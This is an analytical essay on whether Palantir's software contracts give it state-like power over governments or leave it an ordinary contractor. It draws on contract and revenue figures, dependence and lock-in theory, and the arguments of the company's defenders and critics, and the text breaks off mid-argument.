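# Palantir and government: state-like power or ordinary contractor dependence

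## What Palantir does for governments, and what the two descriptions mean

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that helps large organisations combine their data and act on it. It started in 2003 with tools for counterterrorism analysts in the US intelligence agencies. Its customers now include armed forces, police, immigration authorities and health services in several countries, along with a fast-growing number of private firms. Public bodies use the software for some work that only a state may lawfully do, such as choosing targets for air strikes or deciding who may enter the country.

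People disagree about how to describe Palantir's role in government. One view is that it holds a kind of power that belongs to states, because it has become part of how governments find, sort and act on people, and voters cannot remove it. The other is that it is a contractor, and that governments depend on it as they depend on the firms that build their warships or run their payrolls. On this view, the resulting problems are familiar from public purchasing, chiefly price and the difficulty of changing supplier.

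Palantir's critics and defenders can cite the same facts. In 2025 the US Army merged 75 contracts for Palantir's products into a single agreement with a limit of $10 billion. Critics can see this as the Army settling on one company for its data for a decade, while defenders can see it as a bulk discount that doesn't oblige the Army to buy anything. More evidence will settle only part of this disagreement, because the rest is about what "dependence" and "power" mean, and people on both sides switch between the two words as if they meant the same thing.

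### What the software does

A large public body keeps its records in many systems, which different suppliers built at different times. The same person can appear in five of them under three spellings. The US Army has tracked its ammunition in nine systems, which Palantir's software will replace under a $48.1 million award of September 2026, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

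Palantir's software connects to such systems and maps their contents onto one shared model, which the company calls the Ontology. A row in a personnel table and a row in a vehicle log become a person and a truck, with a link that shows who drove the truck and when. According to Palantir's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, the model combines data with logic and actions. Logic means the rules and statistical models that compute something from the data, such as when a depot will run out of shells. Actions are the steps a user can take from the screen, such as ordering more. Staff therefore work with people, places and things, and seldom need to know which old database holds which fact.

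Palantir delivers this through four products. Gotham serves mainly defence and intelligence users, and Foundry is the general-purpose version that hospitals and manufacturers use. Apollo installs and updates the software wherever the customer runs it, including on networks with no internet connection. The Artificial Intelligence Platform, introduced in 2023, connects large language models, many of them supplied by other companies, to the Ontology, so that an AI tool can look up the same objects as a human user and propose or carry out the same actions.

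Palantir says that it is not in the business of collecting, mining or selling data, and that its customers bring data they can already access. If so, any hold it has over a government does not come from owning records about the public. The customer's staff map the data to a model, deciding what counts as a "person" or a "threat", which records feed the model and who may see what. This takes months or years, and Palantir's engineers often work alongside them. The company says it learns what to build next by embedding with users. The resulting mapping is specific to the customer and is stored in Palantir's format.

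Palantir says it competes mainly with its customers' own software projects rather than with other firms. It cites a US military department that spent more than $1 billion on a planning system and never received it. Palantir has a commercial interest in citing such failures, but critics sometimes overlook that the alternative to buying from it has often been a public project that failed.

### Who buys it, and for how much

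Most of the large sums in news reports about Palantir are ceilings, meaning the most a customer may order under an agreement, with no obligation to order anything. Under the enterprise agreement announced in U.S. Army (2025), the Army and other Defense Department agencies may buy Palantir's commercial products for up to ten years, with volume discounts. The announcement describes the $10 billion figure as a maximum, "not any specific obligations or commitments". An Army official described the arrangement as buying "a la carte" in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). Individual orders are far smaller. The two large ones that Observer highlights from late summer 2026 are the ammunition software and $127 million for Palantir's share of the first eight production units of TITAN, a ground station that gathers targeting intelligence.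 Together they total less than 2% of the ceiling.

Contract ceilings still matter because they set how much an agency can buy before anyone has to ask again whether another supplier would do better. Under the Department of Homeland Security's five-year agreement, its component agencies can order Palantir's products at agreed prices without holding separate competitions, according to TechRadar's *Billion-dollar Palantir contract gives DHS unprecedented access to AI tools*.

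Two Pentagon decisions of 2026 went further than a ceiling because they concerned money the department intends to spend. In March, Steve Feinberg, the department's second-ranking official, wrote to commanders that Maven, the military's AI system for analysing battlefield data and identifying targets, would become a program of record (Reuters, carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). A program of record has its own approved requirement and budget line, which makes its funding more durable than a pilot's. In August, Feinberg told officials to find up to $244 million for Palantir's services through March 2027 and to look for more money through December 2028, according to a draft memo reported in Jamison's *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (2026). He did not specify which programmes the money would support. Wakeman's *Pentagon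 hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) noted that the memo contained none of the justifications that US rules require for a direct, or sole-source, award, which is a public contract given to one supplier without competition. Palantir also wins work through competition, as it did with the ammunition award, which followed a three-phase contest.

Palantir's two largest British customers are the health service and the defence ministry. NHS England chose a group led by Palantir in November 2023 to build its Federated Data Platform, which joins hospital records on beds, waiting lists and operating theatres. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that the British government is keeping the company in that role. The newest large customer outside the United States is Poland. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making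 with AI*, reported the signing in November 2026, and the price and five-year term come from Notizie.it's *Polonia, accordo con Palantir da 300 milioni per l’AI militare* (2026).

| Government body | Purpose | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, open to other Defense Department agencies | Enterprise agreement for any of Palantir's commercial products, up to ten years | Ceiling: $10bn | July 2025 |
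| US Defense Department | Maven Smart System | Ceiling: $480m, later raised to $1.3bn | May 2024; raised May 2025 |
| US Defense Department | Finding delays in the production and upkeep of munitions | Up to $244m (draft memo) | August 2026 |
| US Department of Homeland Security, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Five-year purchasing agreement | Ceiling: $1bn | February 2026 |
| ICE | ImmigrationOS, software for managing deportation cases | About $30m | April 2025 |
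| ICE | Moving the visa-vetting system onto Foundry | Not disclosed | October 2026 |
| NHS England | Federated Data Platform, up to seven years | Ceiling: £330m | November 2023 |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Data analysis for military decisions, three years, direct award | About £240m | Late 2025 |
| Polish Ministry of Defence | Maven, five years | About $300m | November 2026 |

Adding up the third column would give a wrong total because it mixes ceilings with commitments. It may also count some money twice, because ICE can buy through its parent department's agreement and Feinberg's March letter put the Army in charge of future contracting with Palantir.

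Revenue is a firmer measure because it records work for which customers owe payment. In its unaudited results for the third quarter of 2026, Palantir (2026) reported revenue of $2.313 billion, including $953 million from the US government and $984 million from US companies. The remaining $376 million or so came from public and private customers abroad. It was the first quarter in which US companies brought in more revenue than the US government, and Palantir presented this as a milestone.

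Despite this milestone, the US government's share of Palantir's revenue stayed at about 41% over the year. According to the figures in The Vanguard USA's *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (2026), the US government had paid $486 million and US companies $397 million a year earlier. Revenue from the US government then grew by 96%, as did the company's total revenue. The share from abroad fell from roughly a quarter to a sixth. For the whole of 2025, Palantir put the public sector, including foreign governments, at 54% of its $4.5 billion in revenue. Its twenty largest customers, out of 954, paid an average of $93.9 million each, which together made up about two-fifths of its revenue.

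### Dependence

A government depends on a supplier to the extent that it needs what the supplier provides and cannot get it elsewhere in time and at a bearable cost. This definition follows the American sociologist Richard Emerson, whose 1962 article *Power-Dependence Relations* remains the standard starting point. Emerson held that B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get them from somebody else. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. He then set the two equal:

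power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The equation applies in both directions. If the US military needs Maven, Palantir also needs the customer that provides two-fifths of its revenue. In Emerson's theory, the difference between the two dependences determines who has the upper hand. That difference is hard to measure here because the harms would be different in kind. Losing the US government as a customer would be a disaster for Palantir's shareholders, while a commander with no substitute ready could face a military disaster if Palantir became unavailable during a war. Neither side can threaten the other lightly, as Emerson's theory predicts when two parties depend heavily on each other.

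He also described four ways the weaker party can restore the balance. It can reduce its desire for what the stronger party provides, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. Governments are trying to find other sources for what Palantir provides. The Polish defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that he would have picked a Polish supplier if one had offered comparable software, and Notizie.it reported that his ministry is developing two systems of its own that might take over by the end of the contract. A European buyers' club that negotiated with Palantir as one customer would be an example of joining with others.

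Emerson explains how much dependence there is at a given moment, but the economist Oliver Williamson better explains how it grows after a contract begins. His book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) describes investments that are worth a great deal inside one relationship and little outside it. Once such investments are made, a buyer that could have chosen among many sellers faces only one, because every rival would have to start from nothing. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

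Suppose an agency spends £50 million on mapping its records, training its staff and building its daily routines around one platform, and only £10 million worth of that work would carry over to another. The other £40 million is the main part of its switching cost, which is everything a customer must spend or lose to move. If a rival offers the same service at the same price, the agency will refuse until the first supplier has raised its charges by about £40 million over the life of the contract. A supplier that uses this margin to get better terms after signing is engaging in hold-up. When the margin is so wide that the customer stays even though it would prefer another supplier, the customer is in lock-in.

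Palantir's business only partly fits Williamson's theory. It fits in that the customer makes more of the specific investment than the supplier, so the risk of hold-up falls mainly on the customer. One hospital's map of its wards and theatres is of little use to anyone else, whereas Palantir can sell the underlying platform to a carmaker the next day. It fits less well with the assumption that a government starts out with many bidders. Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (2026) reports that ICE planned a competition for July 2026 over its visa-vetting system, then cancelled it in favour of Foundry without explaining how it had chosen the product. The field had narrowed to one bidder before the new system existed. Williamson's theory cannot be used to determine whether that was due to ICE's earlier investment in Palantir's tools, a judgement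 that Foundry was better, or politics.

In a 1999 article on public bureaucracies, Williamson argued that some state functions, with foreign affairs as his main example, carry a risk that no discount can offset. The state needs the people who do this work to be loyal and upright, a quality he called probity. He saw this as a reason to keep such work inside the government. His argument shifted the concern from what a supplier can charge to the power its position gives it.

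### Power

Emerson's equation doesn't settle the dispute, because it gives the amount of power a supplier has but not what that power is over. Governments depend on Palantir, so by the equation Palantir has power over them. The same is true of the electricity company, and nobody thinks that the electricity company governs. A supplier that can extract a higher fee could have as much power, by this measure, as one that can decide who gets a visa.

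The sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 essay *The Autonomous Power of the State* separates two things people mean when they call a state strong. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. The two vary independently. An ancient emperor could have anyone within reach put to death, but he needed local lords to collect taxes in a distant province. A modern democracy is nearly the reverse, since it can deduct income tax from wages before workers receive them but cannot lock anyone up for long without a judge.

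Mann listed the ability to store a great mass of information about everyone, and recall it at once, as one of the marks of modern infrastructural power. Palantir sells something very close to this. An immigration office that once needed a week to connect an address, a car and a visa file can do it in minutes, so it can carry out decisions that used to be impractical. The software therefore adds to infrastructural power, but people disagree about who ends up with the added power.

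Mann's own account lends some support to the ordinary-contractor view. He pointed out that the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy, coinage, and standard weights and measures, were never exclusive to the state. They developed in society generally, and states made use of them. Their private origin did not give anyone a share in sovereignty. On this view, data software is another technique that states have borrowed.

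The weak point in that comparison is that no supplier can take writing away once a state's clerks have learned it. Software that a company hosts, updates and licenses is a continuing service, which the company can stop or attach conditions to. Whether a government has acquired a capacity or is only renting one depends on where the system runs, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the government's own staff can keep it going. Poland's defence ministry evidently thought these details mattered. It has said that Maven will run on Polish military infrastructure, with data and keys under national control and no remote access for Palantir, but no independent engineer has yet confirmed this.

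A third possibility follows from the same distinction. The new capacity might belong to whoever runs the executive branch, rather than to the company or the state as a whole, weakening the courts and legislatures that used to benefit from the government's clumsiness. Palantir could then have modest power of its own but a large effect on the balance of power.

### Four tests of state-like power

State-like power here means the ability to make or block decisions that bind the public, without effective control by a legislature, a court or a minister. Each of four questions serves as a test for it, and a company "meets" a test when the true answer points towards state-like power.

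A company meets the exit test when the government cannot leave in time and at a cost it could bear. The test depends on whether the agency could still do its job the following month, so a legal right to leave is not enough to show that the government can. The US government can end almost any contract without showing fault, under a rule called termination for convenience, and Palantir warns investors about contracts with such provisions.

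The company meets the refusal test if it can change what the state can do by withholding its service or attaching conditions to it. Any seller may decline to sell, so a refusal counts only if it removes an option the government would otherwise have had. A supplier can refuse crudely, by switching off a system, or more subtly, through a usage policy, meaning its own rules on what customers may do with its product.

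The rule-setting test is whether the company decides how members of the public are treated. Suppose a screening program flags visa applicants above a certain risk score. The company is carrying out policy if a minister picks the score, but it is making policy if an engineer picks it because nobody else did, regardless of how the contract describes the work. The engineer is then exercising policy discretion, which is the freedom to choose ends, priorities or thresholds that the law or the minister has left open. Default settings are hard to classify because an official may have approved one without thinking about it.

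The company meets the override test if no minister, legislature or court can overrule it without unacceptable consequences. Control must also be effective, so a minister who could change a risk score but has no way to find out that it exists does not count.

The four tests are not equally important. A company can block decisions by refusing and make them by setting rules, so it needs at least one of these abilities to have the relevant kind of power. Override determines whether anyone controls that power. Exit matters mostly through its effect on override, because a minister who can replace a supplier quickly can usually get it to obey in the meantime. A company that meets only the exit test has a dependent customer, but not the relevant kind of power. The answers are also matters of degree and can vary by function. For Palantir, they might differ between a wartime targeting system and a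 hospital's operating theatre schedule.

The tests should classify undisputed cases correctly, and the English East India Company is the clearest case of state-like power. It received its charter in 1600 as a trading venture. In 1765, after the company's army had defeated his forces and those of his allies, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. He had no army capable of taking the grant back. The company owed him a yearly tribute but stopped paying within a decade, which left him without money he had counted on. It assessed the land tax, soon ran the courts, and kept collecting through the famine of 1770. It clearly met the tests of exit, refusal and rule-setting. The answer on override changed over time. Parliament could overrule the company, although no one in Bengal could, but letters from London took months to arrive.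 Parliament established full control only through the Regulating Act of 1773, a second act in 1784 and the abolition of company rule in 1858. In the first years after 1765, the company met all four tests about as fully as a private body ever has.

A firm that sells a ministry its paper and printer ink meets none of these criteria. If it refused to supply the ministry, it would lose a customer, and the ministry could order from a competitor the same afternoon with only a few hours' delay. The firm makes no decisions about citizens, and the government doesn't need an act of parliament to overrule it.

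The confusing cases lie between these, because dependence can be severe without being state-like. A ministry might run its payroll on a 1980s program that only one small company still understands and that would take five years to replace. The company can charge more or less what it likes. By Emerson's measure, it has more power over its customer than most weapons makers have over theirs, and Williamson would call this a textbook hold-up. Yet the company does not set anyone's salary. If it threatened to stop work, a court could order it to perform the contract or award damages, and the minister could settle the matter with money. The dependence costs taxpayers money, but the government still makes every decision about the public.

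The two descriptions call for different remedies. A government that depends too heavily on a contractor needs break clauses (contract terms that let it leave early at a set date), data in open formats, a second supplier ready to step in, and its own staff who understand the system. If a company is setting rules for the public or vetoing what the state may do, these purchasing measures will not be enough. Somebody with a mandate has to take the decision back, through legislation, a court's review or a named minister who answers for it.

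## The case that Palantir is an ordinary contractor

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, told MPs in July 2025 that the company exists "to support democratically elected Governments in delivering the mandate" they have won, subject to the rule of law (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He contrasted it with technology companies that "pick and choose" among government policies. He said that Parliament, ministers and the courts, not company boardrooms, should decide what is right or legal.

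Some people outside the company also think the fear of Palantir is overdone. The Economist made this argument in an August 2026 article carried by the Hindustan Times (2026). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, once sat on the board of The Economist's parent company. The article quoted Ben Moores, who advised Britain's defence secretary on procurement until 2025, as saying that Palantir "wouldn't even make my top 100 of the things I would worry about".

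Put together, the defenders' argument has five premises:

- The customer owns the data and decides what the software is for.
- The customer can end the contract.
- Palantir accounts for a very small part of public spending.
- Governments would find other suppliers harder to replace.
- Customers stay because the product works.

If all five are true, a government that dislikes what Palantir does can overrule or replace it, and the remaining problems are price and quality.

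The argument that Palantir is an ordinary contractor has to rest on things that don't depend on the company's intentions. That excludes Mosley's doctrine of serving elected governments, which has exceptions and which the company could drop. Palantir warns investors that it may turn away customers whose activities it considers inconsistent with its mission or values. Mosley told the MPs that it would never work in China, Russia or Iran, and a few months later he said it would not bid for Britain's digital identity scheme. Defenders can answer that turning away customers doesn't give Palantir a veto over what an existing customer does with the product, but a later chief executive could choose differently.

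### Who controls the data

Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Palantir's business is licensing software and that "the data belongs to the customer". The customer also owns the code its staff write to transform the data, and Mosley said Palantir earns nothing from either. In the NHS, the data controller legally responsible for patient records is usually the trust that runs a group of hospitals. Each trust has its own copy of the software and decides which records go into it and who may see them. The records are stored on Amazon's servers in London, and Mosley said nobody outside the UK can access them.

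Karp presents the software as a restraint on officials. In a letter to shareholders in early 2026, he wrote that it ensures the "state and its agents can see only what ought to be seen", according to a news report on LexisNexis. The software also logs who looked at what, so that an auditor can check later.

Martin Wrigley, an MP who had spent forty years designing such systems, doubted that control was so clear once the platform combined records from several hospitals, each with its own data controller. Mosley replied that the same rules on who can see the data follow it through every later step, including any analysis built on it. His reply did not address which hospital decides what to do with the combined data.

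Palantir's engineers also complicate the case that it is an ordinary contractor. Former employees compare the company with Microsoft, which few people expect to steal their spreadsheets. Prospect's *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (2025) pointed out that Microsoft, unlike Palantir, does not usually send engineers to look over customers' shoulders. The NHS has since apologised for failing to disclose that some Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data. Even so, the Hindustan Times article judged the danger small, because the engineers have no legal permission to browse records for other purposes. Mosley said the engineers' role also shrinks with time. He said the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar now do most of the training in hospitals, and NHS staff run much of the data model without Palantir.

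If the customer is in charge, the safeguards are only as strict as the customer wants. Prospect retells a story from Max Chafkin's biography of Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder and chairman. A former engineer recalled government clients suggesting using the software to look up ex-girlfriends. Palantir's staff would remind them that the system logged every search, then let them look up whoever they wanted. One unnamed engineer's memory is weak evidence of practice today. The story is unflattering to Palantir, but it supports the claim that the customer decides what the software is for.

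### The right to end the contract

Palantir's annual report for 2025 is a useful source on its contracts because US securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about their risks. Palantir says that its contracts generally run for one to five years, that many let the customer leave at any time without giving a reason, and that no customer has to renew. Some large customers have cut their spending or ended their agreements, and Palantir has had to refund part of what they had paid. The US government is not allowed to exercise a contract option more than a year in advance, so officials who sign a long agreement with yearly options get repeated chances to end it.

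At the end of 2025, Palantir put the remaining value of its government contracts at $4.4 billion. It took in about $2.4 billion from governments that year, so they covered less than two years of sales at that pace. Customers could cancel many of the contracts.

However, customers might find it hard to use these rights. Palantir tells investors that high installation costs and long sales cycles "raise the barriers to entry for competition", and the same barriers will also make it harder for a customer to replace Palantir later. Its three largest customers of 2025 had been with it for ten years on average, which could be because the product is very good or because it is very hard to replace.

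Mosley's evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee implies that governments may depend on Palantir without being locked in. He said the technical risk of lock-in was "extremely low". The NHS could move its data and logic to another platform because the data is in open formats and the logic is in common programming languages such as Python. When the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, pressed him, he accepted that the NHS would need a substitute for the connections between Palantir's platform and the hospitals' older systems. He conceded that very useful software arguably "creates a form of dependency", which he thought governments should manage through their contracts.

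### Palantir's share of public spending

A rough calculation supports the claim that Palantir is a small part of public spending. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from the US government would come to about $3.8 billion a year. The federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026), from the audit office that works for Congress. The share is:

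$3.81 billion ÷ $793 billion ≈ 0.48%

Palantir therefore receives about one dollar in every 200 that the federal government spends on contracts. A report by the government's purchasing agency, GSA (2026), gives a total of $812 billion, which lowers the share only to 0.47%. Both estimates compare Palantir's revenue in late 2026 with contract commitments from a year earlier, and treat all of its US government revenue as federal. The share is rising quickly. The same calculation with Palantir's revenue from the third quarter of 2025 gives about 0.25%.

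The British figures are smaller still. The Hindustan Times article puts the expected cost of the NHS's Federated Data Platform at £1.1 billion over seven years, enough to run the NHS in England for two days. That is less than 0.1% of the cost of running it for seven years.

But an agency can depend heavily on a supplier even if it spends little on it. A hospital spends far more on salaries than on oxygen, yet it would have to stop operating very quickly if the oxygen ran out. A better measure of dependence is how much work would stop without the supplier, and for how long. Palantir's share of all federal contracts doesn't measure this, because the total mixes targeting software with aircraft and health insurance. The percentage would be the same whether Palantir was one of twenty suppliers for a given task or the only one.

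Defenders can reply that governments rely on many cheap essentials, and nobody thinks the sellers rule them. A low price also makes the dependence easier to fix. A government that spends half a percent of its contract budget on Palantir could afford to keep a second supplier ready, which it could hardly do for aircraft carriers. This is a good reply as far as money goes, but a second supplier would also need time, trained staff and access to the data, which a government can't buy in an emergency if it hasn't arranged them in advance.

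### Microsoft, Oracle and the problem of replacement

Defenders have a stronger case when they compare Palantir with the NHS's other American suppliers. The NHS relies on Microsoft for email, video meetings and cloud computing, and recently bought 500,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Oracle is its largest supplier of patient-record systems. Palantir's platform sits on top of such systems. Mosley told the MPs that when a hospital uses the platform to schedule an operation, it should write the decision back to its own patient administration system, which remains the authoritative record. A hospital could lose access to its records if it lost its record system, but losing Palantir would remove only a way of combining and acting on them.

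The same comparison helps address the fear that Washington might order an American company to cut off foreign customers. The Hindustan Times article cites an American ban on non-Americans using the latest models from the AI developer Anthropic. A similar order against Microsoft would harm the NHS more than one against Palantir, and in either case the US government, not the supplier, would hold the power.

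Microsoft also leads in sales of AI to the British public sector. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) puts its contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times the total for Palantir, which ranks second. That implies roughly £350 million for Palantir, little more than the £330 million ceiling on its NHS contract alone. This count may predate the contract of about £240 million that the Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir in late 2025. If so, including it would cut Microsoft's lead to less than two to one.

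Lyu and colleagues cite Microsoft's lead as a sign of trouble. They interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services, and one described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes to a product. The comparison with Microsoft therefore makes Palantir look normal but not harmless. Defenders of the ordinary-contractor view can accept this, since they claim only that the problem is familiar.

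Palantir's defenders also argue that it is far better than its rivals, but this makes it harder for them to present it as an ordinary contractor, because a right to leave is less useful when the alternatives are worse. Tom Bartlett, who led the NHS team that helped develop the platform, says that "all the other companies are miles behind". The Hindustan Times article concludes that the NHS would find it almost impossible to replace Palantir's consortium by February 2027, when a break clause lets the NHS leave. If that is right, the NHS is heavily dependent on Palantir. Rivals insist that they are ready to take over, according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*, but Palantir's defenders call a switch to an untested alternative "a significant gamble".

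Defenders' best answer is that a customer who stays with a supplier because it prefers the best one is not locked in. Sir Tom Copinger-Symes, a recently retired British lieutenant general, made this point about weapons, asking, "would we buy the third-best tank just because it's British?" He also warned that Palantir's marketing can make it look like a complete AI provider when it is one supplier in a much longer chain. Some of the company's apparent power may come from such marketing, which governments have helped to spread. A former official dismissed its much-publicised "strategic partnership" with the Ministry of Defence as "a complete fantasy" that government advisers had promoted because it would look good.

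### Whether customers stay because the product works

Some customers have plainly chosen Palantir on its merits, or at least believed they were. In 2016 the company had to sue the US Army to win a second chance at a contract, and nine years later the Army signed the agreement with the $10 billion ceiling. Existing customers also tend to buy more. The Vanguard USA reported that Palantir's net dollar retention, which compares existing customers' spending with a year earlier, reached 165% in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes companies as well as governments. In Bedfordshire, police reviewed 62% more child-protection incidents during an eight-day trial of the software, though the trial was too short to show whether the gain would last.

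The NHS offers a better test because many hospitals use the software and many do not. Mosley has pointed to 110,000 additional operations at the forty or so trusts that use it to schedule inpatients. The figure came from an NHS dashboard that counted every additional operation since 2020, including operations to clear the pandemic backlog. In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, objected that NHS England lacked sufficient evidence to say that the platform had directly caused such improvements. When The Economist pressed him, Mosley conceded, "You can't say that the 110,000 operations only happened because of Palantir," but he maintained that the software was clearly having an effect.

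NHS England also credits Palantir's discharge tool with a 15% fall in delays in sending patients home. The Health Foundation, a think tank, compared trusts that used the tool with trusts that did not, and found that delays fell no faster at the trusts that used it. This comparison is more informative than the 15% figure, because delays can fall everywhere for reasons unrelated to the software. However, trusts weren't assigned the tool at random, so those that adopted it may have had harder problems to begin with.

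Palantir's critics have also used weak numbers. Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the company's NHS work, found that nearly a third of the trusts using the theatre-scheduling tool performed fewer procedures after adopting it. Like the figure of 110,000 operations, this finding lacks a comparison group.

Mosley attributes part of the disappointment to low use, which he blames on the NHS's decision not to make the platform compulsory. The Week, citing the London Review of Books, reports a health department official's figures that 139 trusts were "live" on the platform by June 2026, but 52 of them used none of its applications. LBC reported that Mosley has also told critical MPs that adoption exceeded its targets. Both could be true if the targets counted trusts that had installed the platform, whether or not they used it. Low use can't explain the Health Foundation's result, which concerned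 trusts that did use the tool. The average may still hide gains in some places. Greater Manchester could already do everything the platform does, and more, without Palantir, while hospitals that had only recently given up paper records had much more to gain.

If the benefits prove modest and the NHS keeps Palantir anyway, something other than proven performance must explain the decision. One possibility is hope, since Bartlett values the platform partly as a base for future AI tools. Another is the difficulty of switching. According to The Week, ministers are preparing to extend the contract because they have concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive". The health secretary, Yvette Cooper, has told MPs that she wants to use the NHS to develop British AI. If she would prefer another supplier and keeps Palantir only because of the disruption, the NHS is locked in.

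If the benefits are modest, the NHS would also need Palantir less than either side tends to assume. The 52 trusts that use none of its applications would hardly be affected if it disappeared. The dependent hospitals would be those that have moved their daily work onto the platform. A hospital that gave up its old system for scheduling operations would have to rebuild it, even if Palantir's version was no better.

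The defenders would then have to drop the claim that customers stay because the product works, but they could still conclude that Palantir is an ordinary contractor. Public bodies often keep mediocre systems because replacing them is a nuisance, and the usual remedy is a new competition, which the government is reportedly planning for this contract. The government will have to make its next decision with little evidence. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, will report on the platform this winter, but the final evaluation that NHS England commissioned from Imperial College London isn't due until 2029, two years after the break clause.

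## The case that Palantir holds state-like power

People who reject the ordinary-contractor view have two separate arguments. A committee of British MPs holds that relying on one foreign supplier for health, defence and policing leaves the country exposed if the software stops working or a foreign government obtains the data. Some scholars and commentators go further, arguing that a company takes part in governing when it supplies the categories officials use to understand the public and decide how to treat it, even if its software works perfectly.

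### One foreign supplier in many public services

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026) in June, after the inquiry at which Mosley gave evidence. The committee's MPs, who came from several parties, listed lock-in among four barriers to digital government. They found ministers "worryingly comfortable" with depending on a few large suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. "Palantir concerns us most," they wrote, according to Carroll's *MPs Tell Government to End £330m NHS Contract With Palantir* (2026). They cited its work for the American military and immigration services, and a co-founder's criticism of the idea of a national health service.

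The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, explained its reasoning a few days later in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026). She argued that a government with few suppliers can't bargain hard on price and gives attackers a single target, and that decisions made overseas could disrupt British services. She noted that Palantir started with pandemic work for a nominal £1 and has won more than £500 million of public contracts since 2023. Palantir's customers now include a financial regulator and the electricity grid operator, according to the newsletter writer europeanpowell in *One end date is not an exit*.

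These customers don't share one system, and even the hospital trusts run separate copies, so a fault in one place won't necessarily spread. The committee's worry applies better to events that would hit every customer at once, such as an order from the US government, the company's collapse or a faulty update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide in a morning, including many in English doctors' surgeries.

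The committee made a long list of recommendations, which Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* set out. The main ones bearing on Palantir were that the government should:

- use the break clause to leave the NHS contract, and publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026;
- replace the platform with one built in-house or by a British-owned supplier;
- say who authorised Palantir's access to patient data, when, and under what law;
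- explain the Ministry of Defence's direct award to Palantir;
- set targets for using more suppliers, and make public bodies favour open-source software;
- say how it would protect citizens' data if the United States used its legal powers to demand them.

Ministers don't have to follow such recommendations. In October they agreed to write a strategy for ending lock-in but neither accepted nor ruled out using the break clause, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). In November they decided to keep Palantir in the NHS until March 2029 and hold a new competition, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*.

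The committee stressed that other companies can supply the same kind of "middleware", software that connects an organisation's databases to the programs its staff use, according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). This seems to undercut the rest of its case, because Palantir's presence is less obviously dangerous if other companies can replace it. Both claims can be true only because a rival would need time to take over.

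Bill McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy at the Cabinet Office, thinks the MPs picked the wrong company. *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, his article, points to the software on every civil servant's desktop. The committee's evidence partly supports him. Computer Weekly reports that the committee's main example of a failing market was the tax authority's ten-year, £472 million contract with Amazon, the only bidder.

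The vulnerability argument is a good reason to spread contracts among suppliers and prepare for emergencies, but it is weaker support for the claim that Palantir holds state-like power. As Palantir's defenders point out, Washington would hold the power behind an American cut-off, and hackers who broke in would have power only until someone removed them.

### How categories could give a supplier a share in governing

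In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott explained why categories matter to governments. Officials can't tax or police a society they don't understand, so they simplify it. They gave people fixed surnames and drew maps that showed one owner for each field. Villagers might also have had the right to graze animals on the field after the harvest, but the map didn't show that. Courts and tax collectors worked from the map, so villagers could lose the grazing right even though nobody had abolished it.

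Palantir's Ontology is a map of this sort. *The Seer and the Seen* (2022), Andrew Iliadis and Amelia Acker's study of 155 of Palantir's surveillance patents, describes the company as an infrastructural platform, which is important because of how it structures an agency's data and gives people access to them. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, argues more broadly in *The Tech Coup* (2024) that governments have handed technology companies tasks that used to define the state, along with the expertise needed to supervise them. She argues that the companies do this work without the duties that bind public bodies, such as answering requests for information, and she wants those duties to apply to companies that do government work under contract.

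*Palantir and the State's Nervous System*, published in International Policy Digest, makes the argument about Palantir most directly. It argues that a government may own its data and still lose control, because it needs somebody else's system to make the data usable. This can happen in four connected steps, illustrated here with an imaginary immigration office.

Once the office joins its visa files to police, tax and vehicle records, it has to decide questions that didn't arise when the databases were separate, such as whether two people at the same address count as a household. Joining records also changes who is visible to the authorities. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who observed the Los Angeles Police Department's use of Palantir and other data systems, reported in 2017 that police databases had come to include people who had never had direct contact with the police.

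Over the next few years, caseworkers stop opening the old databases and managers set targets that assume the faster search, so the office comes to rely on the combined data. Something like this may have happened at Britain's grid operator, which reportedly said that its critical processes depended too heavily on Palantir for it to put the contract out to competition. europeanpowell's newsletter reports this claim third-hand. The operator also had a reason to describe itself as dependent, because the claim helped to justify a direct award.

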